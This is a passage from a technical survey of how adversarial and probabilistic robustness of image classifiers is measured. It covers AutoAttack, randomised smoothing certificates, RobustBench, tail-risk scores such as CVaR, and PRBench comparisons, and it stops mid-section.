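*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports results for eleven ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Changing the attack also reversed the ranking of one pair of models. A Wide ResNet beat a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, though the second gap is only seven images.

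The error can be much larger when a defence hides useful gradients (gradient masking). Croce and colleagues found one model on which Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. That was suspicious because an attack with less information should usually do worse. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the model's accuracy fell to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack.

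Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for this kind of mistake. Doubling the number of steps should not make an attack more successful; if it does, the attack had not finished. An attack with a large enough perturbation budget should succeed on every image. Random noise should succeed less often than the attack. A model can pass all these checks and still have an undiscovered weakness.

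A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robustness. One method uses a limit on how fast the model's output can change as the image changes. If the top label leads the runner-up by m, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than m/K can change the label. With a lead of 0.5 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.25. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A larger majority gives a larger radius within which the vote can't change, but this guarantee holds only with high probability (99.9% in a common setup).

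Certifying every robust image is impractical for large networks because exact verification is NP-complete. Faster methods fail to certify some robust images, so certified accuracy can be lower than true worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under attack can be higher, so the two measures together give a range. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 66.07% for a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The classifier labeled 74.41% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack made it misclassify 7.45% of those, which leaves about 69%. Its true worst-case accuracy is therefore probably between 66% and 69%.

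Mangal, Leino and colleagues value certificates mainly because new attacks can't break a valid one, though they can lower an empirical score. A fast certifier can also run while the model is in use, so the model can decline to answer when it has no certificate. They admit that an attacker could exploit this by forcing the model to decline. Such a certificate also guarantees only that the label matches the one the model gives the unperturbed image, and that label may be wrong. They also concede that few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

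### RobustBench in 2026

When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, the CIFAR-10 board for ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 had 98 models, none published after 2024, so its top score of 75.28% was at least a year and a half old. The CIFAR-100 board at the same radius had 38 models, the CIFAR-10 board at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had 20, and the ImageNet board at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 had 30.

Scores on ImageNet are lower, even though the radius is half as large. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on ten robust ImageNet models, most of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images, and found accuracies from 27.7% to 53.9%. They tested only a selection of models, so the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard may be higher.

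Scionis and colleagues also examined how far such scores can be trusted. An AutoAttack score does not show how close the attack came to the worst case, so a high score could mean a strong model or a weak attack. They assembled a larger pool of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools a model, and recorded the best result from any attack for each image. They then built smaller suites from that pool and tested them on 13 models they had not used in designing the suites.

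For ℓ∞ perturbations at the standard radii, their largest suite found slightly fewer failures than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under the ℓ2 norm, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and by almost 5 points more for one ImageNet model (from 20.3% to 15.5%). The ℓ∞ scores on the leaderboard thus seem close to the lowest that known gradient attacks can reach, although an unknown attack could still lower them.

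The rankings are less secure. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. The choice of norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first against ℓ∞ attacks kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ radius, but only 9.1% when the attack used the ℓ1 norm, which limits the total change across all pixels. A worst-case score is strong evidence of how a model handles the perturbation set tested, but may be very weak evidence of how it handles another. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy over a range of radii, as Carlini and colleagues also advised in 2019.

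### An audit with planted examples

Adversarial accuracy is still an average over images, so it doesn't show how fragile the weakest ones are. Jung and Szyller tried to expose these images with "canaries", training examples that an auditor plants. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant records to see whether a model memorises them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and had four steps:

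1. They trained a reference network and used it to estimate how far the true label's lead over the runner-up could fall within a radius of 8/255. They selected the 500 training images, 1% of the total, with the lowest estimates.
2. They left each picture unchanged but replaced its label with the runner-up, so that a cat might now carry the label "dog".
3. They trained a new network on the altered dataset with PGD adversarial training, then checked which planted images it classified with the false label. It had learned 67.40% of them, or 337 images.
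4. They ran PGD on those 337 images, looking for a perturbation within 8/255 that would restore the original label. It succeeded on 91.10% of them, or 307 images.

On the ordinary test set, PGD with the same budget made the network misclassify only 36.82% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the planted images expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

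The audit is less comparable to the standard test than it looks. An attack in the standard test turns a right answer into a wrong one, whereas the perturbation in the audit corrects a wrong answer that the network learned from a false label. The planted images also come from the training set, and Jung and Szyller picked them because they seemed to lie near a decision boundary. One would expect a high success rate for a falsely labelled image surrounded by correctly labelled images of the same class.

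Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched each planted image with a training image of the same class and a similar estimated lead, and left its label unchanged.

| | Planted images | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 500 | 500 |
| Share the network labelled as the runner-up | 67.40% | 23.80% |
| Share of those that PGD restored to the true label | 91.10% | 99.16% |
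| Average radius needed | 3.87/255 | 2.82/255 |

Once the network made the runner-up mistake, PGD corrected it even more easily on the controls. The false labels made the mistake more common but not easier to reverse. Jung and Szyller infer that naturally fragile images already exist in the training data and that planting makes them easier to observe. The experiment supports that inference, but it doesn't show that the standard attack overlooked failures on the test images, or that the network's true adversarial accuracy is below the measured 51.31%.

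The audit is also hard to use for ranking defences. Jung and Szyller report restoration rates of 91.10% for PGD training and 64.29% for TRADES, another form of adversarial training, although the two have similar standard scores. Most of the apparent difference comes from the denominator, which includes only the planted images whose false labels the network learned. The TRADES network had learned 98% of them. As a share of all 500 planted images, the PGD attack restored about 61% in the PGD-trained network and 63% in the TRADES network. The rate also depends on memorisation. In a separate run, planting ten copies of each image instead of one raised the share of false labels learned from 25.0% to 60.2%, and the restoration rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

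Jung and Szyller repeated the audit on two certified defences and never restored a true label within a certified radius. For the smoothed classifier, the average certified radius was 0.449 on ordinary images but 0.061 on planted ones, so the certificates showed that the planted images were fragile.

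## Measures between the average and the worst case

Some researchers think the most useful score lies between the average and the worst case. In 2021, *Robustness between the worst and average case*, by Rice, Bair and colleagues, argued that the worst case can overstate the risk from regions of the perturbation set that have practically no probability, while the average can hide small but non-negligible regions where the loss is high. They thought it very likely that people want something in between.

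To compare the proposals, suppose the perturbation distribution makes ten perturbations of an image equally likely. The model's loss is 0.1 on eight of them, 1 on the ninth and 5 on the tenth. If this is cross-entropy loss, the model gives the true label a probability of about 90% on the first eight, 37% on the ninth and under 1% on the tenth. It is right on the first eight, wrong on the tenth, and could be right or wrong on the ninth.

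The average loss is 0.68. If all ten perturbations had a loss of 0.68, the average would be the same, but the model would classify them all correctly, because the true label would always have more than half of the probability. The maximum loss is 5, and it would still be 5 if the tenth perturbation had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

### Averaging powers of the loss

Rice and colleagues raise each loss to a power q, take the average, and then take the q-th root:

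q-norm of the loss = ( average over δ drawn from r of L(f(x + δ), y)^q )^(1/q)

This norm is unrelated to the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms used to limit the size of a perturbation. At q = 1, the norm is the average loss. As q grows, the highest losses count for more and the norm approaches the maximum loss. In the example, it is 0.68 at q = 1, about 1.61 at q = 2, 3.97 at q = 10 and 4.89 at q = 100.

Every perturbation contributes to the q-norm, but at high q the small losses add almost nothing. If the eight small losses rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average would nearly double, to 1.32, but the 10-norm would stay at 3.97.

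Random sampling estimates the q-norm poorly when q is high because it seldom draws the perturbations that matter most. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampler that starts from the perturbation distribution and uses the model's gradient to shift gradually towards perturbations with higher loss. They estimate the q-norm as the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

### Where the ranking reverses

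The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks under uniform perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. It shows losses averaged over images, so lower is better. The last column comes from PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
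| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network has a lower average loss than the adversarially trained one but is worse at q = 10. Interpolating between the two columns puts the crossing at around q = 5 to 8. The network trained on random perturbations is still better than the adversarially trained one at q = 10 but worse at q = 100, and the crossing is probably nearer to 10. An assessor would therefore choose the network trained on random perturbations at q = 10 and the adversarially trained one at q = 100.

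These networks date from 2021, so the levels are weak evidence about current models. The reversal is also in loss, which depends on a model's confidence as well as its errors. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, ordinary and adversarially trained networks differed by only about one percentage point in accuracy under weak noise. Much of the gap between 0.453 and 0.733 may therefore come from lower confidence in correct answers.

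Even q = 1,000 is a long way from the worst case. If perturbations with a loss of 10 or more have a total probability v, the q-norm is at least 10 × v^(1/q). For an image whose scores equal the ordinary network's averages, the q-norm at q = 1,000 is 4.991, so v must be below 10^−300, assuming the estimate is accurate. PGD still found perturbations with an average loss of 18.

Rice and colleagues also tested a simpler perturbation set, made up of flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops, and the scores rose much faster with q. An ordinary network had a loss of 2.450 at q = 10 and 4.889 at q = 1,000, and the highest loss they found averaged 5.625. At q = 1,000, the score was 87% of the worst loss found, compared with 28% for pixel perturbations. The same q can therefore give a score much closer to the worst case for one perturbation set than for another.

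### Quantiles of the loss

Robey and colleagues objected that q has no clear relationship to robustness, which makes it hard to choose or interpret. They proposed the ρ-essential supremum, which ignores a stated fraction ρ of perturbations:

ρ-essential supremum = smallest u such that the probability of a loss above u is at most ρ

Financial analysts call this quantity value at risk. At a tolerance of 0.1, it equals 1 in the example, because only one perturbation in ten has a loss above 1. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the measure is 0 when the error probability is at most ρ and 1 when it is higher. Its average over images is then the share of images that fail ProbAcc.

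The tolerance is easy to explain to an operator, but the score doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are. If the tenth loss were 50 instead of 5, the score would still be 1. The score can also jump when the tolerance changes a little. In the example, it is 5 at any tolerance below 0.1 and 0.1 at a tolerance of 0.2.

A tolerance of one half doesn't always give the average loss, even when the perturbation distribution is symmetric, because the losses can still be skewed. Robey and colleagues write that it does for symmetric distributions, such as a uniform one. But in the example, where all ten perturbations are equally likely, the score at one half is 0.1 and the average is 0.68.

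In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) identified another defect. A model can misclassify the unaltered image and still receive a loss of zero for it if it classifies nearly all of the perturbed versions correctly. They give the example of a classifier whose decision boundary has a thin spike that reaches just far enough to include one image. The spike takes up so little of the ball around the image that it falls within the tolerance. They fix this by taking the larger of the loss on the unaltered image and the quantile. An assessor can add this check with almost no extra work.

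### The average over the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, answers the complaint about excluded cases by averaging over them. For a worst fraction p, Bungert and colleagues write it as

CVaR = minimum over α of [ α + (average of max(L − α, 0)) / p ]

Here L is the loss on a random perturbation and α is a threshold. For the worst 20% in the example, α is 1. Only the tenth loss exceeds this threshold, by 4, so the average excess over all ten perturbations is 0.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2, and adding α gives 3, the average of the two highest losses.

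At p = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and it rises towards the maximum as p shrinks. In the example it is 0.68 at p = 1, 1.26 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.2 and 5 at p = 0.1. CVaR is never lower than the ρ-essential supremum for the same fraction. It leaves out the rest of the distribution, so the eight small losses could rise to 0.9 without changing the average of the worst 20%.

Bungert and colleagues show that if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals the error probability divided by p, capped at 1. With p = 1%, an image on which 0.5% of perturbations cause an error scores 0.5, and any image with an error probability of 1% or more scores 1. This capped ratio is the ramp loss for which Raman and colleagues proved that learning is possible.

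Robey and colleagues introduced CVaR mainly because the quantile is hard to optimise. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and adjusts α until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the excess. In their tests, this method gave the lowest average loss over the worst 5% of perturbations among the methods they compared.

PRBench, a later comparison, is less favourable to CVaR training. Zhang and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network with CVaR, and its clean accuracy was 89.91%. Of the images it classified correctly, 92.56% passed ProbAcc at a tolerance of 0.01. That is about 83% of all test images, compared with 85% for ordinary training and 89% for training on uniform noise. CVaR training also took 61 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 3 seconds for training on noise. Robey and colleagues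 had found CVaR training about nine points better than ordinary training at almost the same radius, so the result seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

The retrained network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but almost none under stronger attacks, so its resistance to PGD was probably due to gradient masking. This is not evidence against using CVaR as a score, because an assessor can compute it for any network, however it was trained. PRBench uses CVaR only for training.

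### Entropic value at risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, objected that CVaR overlooks everything outside the tail. Their training method uses the entropic value at risk, or EVaR:

EVaR = minimum over z > 0 of [ (1/z) × ln( (average of e^(zL)) / p ) ]

The exponential gives high losses much more weight, but every loss is included in the average. For the same p, EVaR is at least as high as CVaR and no higher than the maximum. In the example, EVaR is about 4.36 with p = 0.2.

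The next table shows how each score changes when the eight small losses in the example rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, when the highest loss rises from 5 to 50.

| Score | Original | Small losses rise to 0.9 | Highest loss rises to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.68 | 1.32 | 5.18 |
| 2-norm | 1.61 | 1.80 | 15.8 |
| ρ-essential supremum, ρ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3 | 3 | 25.5 |
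| EVaR, p = 0.2 | 4.36 | 4.45 | 43.3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 50 |

EVaR responds only slightly to the ordinary cases, rising by 2% when the average nearly doubles. In this example it is mostly a more pessimistic tail measure. An assessor who cares about ordinary perturbations would probably learn more by reporting the average alongside CVaR.

### Allowing for the wrong distribution

All of these scores depend on a perturbation distribution that may be wrong. To account for this, an evaluator can take the worst score over a family of distributions, as in distributionally robust optimisation.

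CVaR is already a score of this kind, as *Adaptive sampling for stochastic risk-averse learning* points out. It equals the highest average loss under any distribution that multiplies each perturbation's probability by at most 1/p. In the example, p = 0.2, so an adversary can raise each probability from 10% to at most 50%. The adversary puts half the weight on the loss of 5 and half on the loss of 1, which gives 3 again.

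EVaR, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, corresponds to a different family of distributions, those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most ln(1/p). Within this limit, the adversary can put about 86% of the weight on the loss of 5, which makes EVaR higher than CVaR.

This second reading makes CVaR more useful to an operator who is unsure about the noise. If the average loss over the worst 1% is acceptable, the average loss in use will be acceptable too, even if some perturbations are 100 times as common as expected. The guarantee does not cover perturbations that the original distribution excludes.

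Zhang and colleagues go further in PRASS, which searches for a perturbation distribution on which the model does badly and then trains the model to reduce EVaR under that distribution. Like Robey and colleagues, they want robustness to most perturbations, and they do not present the method as a replacement for adversarial risk.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, assumes only that the assessor knows the mean of the inputs and their covariance, which describes how the pixel values vary together:

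worst-case CVaR = maximum, over all distributions with that mean and covariance, of CVaR

This family includes distributions with heavy tails, which produce extreme inputs more often than Gaussian noise does. Kishida took a small network that classifies 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and tested it on inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance as the images of "6". The margin is the network's score for "6" minus its highest score for any other digit, so a negative margin is an error.

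| Input distribution | Average margin | Share classified correctly | Average of the worst 20% of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

The other two distributions gave results close to those of the power law. Only Student's t, which has heavy tails, produced a negative average in the worst 20%. An assessor who measured the mean and covariance correctly but assumed normal noise would have missed those failures.

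The bound is loose because it has to hold for such a wide family of distributions. For 64 pixels, the squared distance of an input from the mean, scaled by the covariance, averages 64. The worst 20% can therefore average as much as 64/0.2 = 320, if all the other inputs equal the mean. Under normally distributed noise, the worst 20% average only about 80. Kishida's method also requires solving an optimisation problem with a matrix that has a row for every input and hidden neuron. The matrix has 97 rows for this network but would have many more for one that classifies photographs.

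### A tail of images

The tail can also consist of images instead of perturbations. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, studied the highest error rate that an adversary can cause by moving the data distribution a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. For a finite set of images and a small enough ε,

worst error rate = ordinary error rate + ε / (smallest margin)

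where the smallest margin is the distance from the nearest correctly classified image to an error. The adversary does best by spending the whole budget on that image. If a model misclassifies 3 of 100 images and the smallest margin among the rest is 0.5, a budget of 0.001 raises the error rate from 3% to 3.2%.

With a larger budget, the adversary can affect more images. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the best classifier is then the one that maximizes the average margin of its most fragile images. This average is CVaR applied to distances across the dataset. It could complement adversarial accuracy, which doesn't measure how close the images still classified correctly are to failing.

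### Choosing q and the tolerance

The complaint that q has no direct meaning as a risk is fair, but q-norms do imply a limit on the probability of error. For each image, with 0.69 again as the smallest cross-entropy loss at which a network can err,

error probability ≤ (q-norm / 0.69)^q

At q = 1, this bound is the same as the earlier one, which uses the average loss and helps little with rare failures. At q = 10, a score of 0.17 guarantees at most one error in a million. But the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of the q-norm. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, 500 random draws per image gave the ordinary network a score of 1.216 at q = 1,000, while their own sampler gave 4.991.

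A tolerance is easier to interpret than q, but someone still has to justify it. Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation, keeping the value that performed best on held-out data. This is a sensible way to tune a training method, but it can't establish how much risk an operator should accept. Kishida recommends setting the tail fraction according to the failures the application can tolerate, allowing for the size of the dataset and errors in the estimated mean and covariance, and then checking CVaR on held-out data.

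An assessor can also put off choosing a tolerance p by reporting CVaR at several values, from 1 down to the smallest that the number of draws can support. If one model is better at every value, the choice of tolerance doesn't change the ranking. If the curves cross, as the q-norms did for Rice's networks, the operator can see at which tolerances each model is better.

### Dependence on the distribution

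A small p protects against some errors in the assumed distribution, but it also makes the score more sensitive to such errors. Suppose the assessor has overlooked a kind of noise that occurs 0.1% of the time and produces a loss of 18. Including it raises the average loss by at most 0.018, but it can raise the average over the worst 1% by as much as 1.8. A team that reports only the tail score should therefore be much more confident in its assumed distribution than one that reports the average.

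*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a more general result for losses with heavy tails. A change of size ε in the distribution can shift CVaR by an amount on the order of ε^(λ/(1+λ)), where a smaller λ means heavier tails, and this term is unavoidable. With λ = 1, which corresponds to losses with finite variance, a change of 0.0001 can shift CVaR by an amount on the order of 0.01.

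Tail measures also can't replace a separate attack when someone may tamper with the images. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, perturbations as damaging as those PGD found were so unlikely under uniform noise that even an average over the worst millionth of draws would hardly reflect them.

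## Does robustness to random perturbations predict robustness to chosen ones?

If one score implied the other, an assessor would need only one test. The implication holds in one direction by definition, because a network's PR over all images can't be lower than its true adversarial accuracy over the same perturbation set. But assessors would usually rather draw conclusions about attacks from a random test, which is easy to run.

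Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that robustness to random perturbations and robustness to chosen ones are closely linked. If a network makes even a few errors on noisy copies of an image, simple geometry suggests that an error lies very close to the image itself. Ford and colleagues therefore think adversarial examples can be explained without the rare pockets, missed by random sampling, that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

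### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a fraction p of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, then

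distance to the boundary = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 1% it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 (about 25 of the 255 steps in pixel value) the boundary is 0.23 away.

Random noise changes every pixel, so its typical length is σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of pixel values. At σ = 0.1, this length is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A network can therefore be right on 99% of random perturbations of length 38.8 and still be wrong on a chosen one 167 times shorter.

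| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate on noisy copies from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to a flat decision boundary. For that boundary to be at least 0.5 away, the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10, a network can fail on at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. So if boundaries are roughly flat, even a PR of 99.99% means there is an adversarial example well inside that radius.

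The gap is wider under the ℓ∞ norm. In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, with 3,072 weights of equal size, the margin an image needs to withstand 99% of uniform random draws is about a fortieth of the margin it needs to withstand an attacker with the same radius.

### How well real networks fit the formula

The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error. They then used PGD to look for the nearest error and compared its distance with the formula's prediction. For most images, the two were close. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its noise levels.

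The prediction can be poor for a single picture. On one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle", which implies that the boundary with that label is about 0.25 away. An attack aimed at the same label succeeded at a distance of 0.19, but an attack that could use any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

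For curved boundaries, the formula can be wrong in either direction. A classifier that errs only on points more than 5.71 away from a CIFAR-10 image would fail on about 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1, just like the flat one, but its nearest error would be 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin spike of misclassified points could reach almost to the image and contain practically none of the noisy copies.

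A weaker statement about the noisy copies, rather than the original, holds for every classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction p of noisy copies cause errors, at least half of all the copies are within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error for five networks and found it close to the maximum the inequality allows. A developer would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise to make noisy images much harder to attack.

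Ford and colleagues also found an exception to the link. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

They suggest using noise to check claims of adversarial robustness. They tested several published defences that relied on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a new defence greatly raises adversarial accuracy without improving accuracy in noise, an assessor should suspect that the attack was too weak, though the digit network shows that this suspicion can be wrong.

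Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. Kindermans and Staats (2022) found more mixed evidence in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, whereas adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they restricted the attack to images that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

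Noise training can remove most adversarial errors in a simple, controlled setting, but later benchmarks show that it has done much less for networks that classify photographs.

### Turning a noise score into a certificate

A network that scores well on noisy images isn't necessarily robust to attack, but a different classifier built from it can be provably robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies the voting method described earlier. The method takes any network f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label f gives most often to noisy copies of an image.

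Suppose there are two labels and f gives the leading one to a share p_A of the noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The leading label's share then falls, and the question is by how much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where the share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length of δ / σ )

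The vote stays the same while this is above one half, which is true for every shift shorter than

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.1 can reduce the share to 91%, a shift of 0.2 to 63%, and a shift of 0.23 to 50%.

This is the same 0.23 as before, because p_A is 1 − p. We should expect to find an error of f at this distance, whereas g's label can't change within it. If an attacker moves the image by 0.2, f might misclassify the moved image but would still give the original label to most noisy copies of it.

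When there are more labels, the assessor can also use the runner-up's share, p_B:

certified radius = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone.

The assessor has to estimate the shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, so a large radius requires heavy noise. An ordinary network classifies such noisy images badly because it wasn't trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images.

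Heavier noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of these images correctly and had a certificate at radius 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certificate at radius 3 for 12%.

These radii are small for an ImageNet picture. A perturbation of length 1 can change a thousand of the picture's more than 150,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. The usual ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet may change every value by 4 steps, which gives a length of about 6, so none of these certificates covers it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise, and several negative results about smoothing.

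An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier g, which classifies many noisy copies of an image to make each prediction. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Smoothing can't turn the PR scores in most benchmarks into useful certificates. Those scores usually come from uniform noise, but the smoothing theorem requires Gaussian noise. The benchmark noise is also very weak. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. If a model correctly classified 99% of noisy copies under Gaussian noise with that standard deviation, the certified radius would be only 0.04.

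### Networks with high PR and no adversarial accuracy

PRBench is the broadest comparison of the two scores, covering 229 networks trained on seven datasets with ten architectures and 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues estimated each image's PR from 100 random draws. The table shows four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested under uniform noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average PR, radius 0.03 | Average PR, radius 0.1 |
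|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 82.32% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | near 0% | 99.41% | 92.14% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% |

At radius 0.03, close to the standard 8/255, PR varies by only two points across the networks, while accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to 46%. An assessor could not tell from PR alone which network resists attacks. A larger radius separates the networks better, but the Gaussian-noise network still has a PR of 92% and almost no adversarial accuracy.

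Among networks with ordinary training, PR can also be much higher without any gain in accuracy under attack. The largest transformer in PRBench, ViT-L, has a PR of 92.13% at radius 0.1, about 30 points above the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, but both have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The geometry would lead us to expect this. A low PR is some evidence that a model is vulnerable to attacks, since it means that even undirected changes often succeed, but a high PR is very little evidence that the model can withstand them.

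### Does PR come free with adversarial training?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the same results that adversarial training improves PR "for free". Every adversarial training method they tested raised PR, usually by more than methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate PR training methods.

But PRBench's PR scores leave out images that a network misclassifies before noise is added, which are 16% of the test set for the PGD network and only 5% for the ordinary one. As with ProbAcc earlier, multiplying the PR score by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all test images. The products below do not appear in PRBench, and they may be slightly low because noise occasionally corrects a wrong prediction.

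| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At radius 0.03, the ordinary network is about nine points more accurate than the adversarially trained (PGD) network. At radius 0.1, it is more than 22 points less accurate. By interpolation, the two are equally accurate near radius 0.05, or about 14 steps in pixel value. Compared with ordinary training, the PGD network would therefore be less accurate for an operator who expects light noise but much more accurate for one who expects heavy noise.

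But the operator could also train a network on Gaussian noise. That network does better than the PGD network at the first three radii and equally well at 0.12. If nobody will attack the system, it looks like the better choice on this test.

The comparison changes again with a different kind of noise. In PRBench's test with Gaussian noise at radius 0.1, the product is about 79% for the PGD network, 78% for the Gaussian-noise network and 63% for the uniform-noise network. The uniform-noise network lost 14 points because of the change in noise, while the PGD network lost less than two. Adversarial training therefore has an advantage for an operator who isn't sure what the noise will be like.

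The claim that adversarial training also provides PR is weakest for transformers that start from pretrained weights. At radius 0.1, all five such models in PRBench have a higher product with ordinary training than with PGD training (about 91% against 86% for ViT-L). At radius 0.12, this is still true for two of them. Developers now often start from pretrained models, so the ResNet-18 figures probably overstate how much adversarial training improves robustness to noise.

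Adversarial accuracy also doesn't predict which of the adversarially trained networks handles noise best. PRBench has six such ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 44.8% to 49.1%. The one with the lowest adversarial accuracy has the highest product at radius 0.1 (about 85%). Ranking the networks by product gives the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, but among these, clean accuracy predicted performance under noise better than adversarial accuracy did.

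Rice and colleagues found a ranking reversal between average and worst-case loss, which fits the same pattern. Adversarial training gives a network a high PR on the images it already classifies correctly, but it also makes the network misclassify more images.

### Training aimed at PR

Two recent methods modify adversarial training to target PR, and their results show how much the two scores can diverge. If the scores measured the same thing, training for one would improve both.

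*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called AT-PR. Zhao compares ordinary adversarial training to finding the tallest peak in a landscape, and says that someone who wants probabilistic robustness should look for the widest one. A tall, narrow peak contains few errors, so removing it hardly changes the probability of failure.

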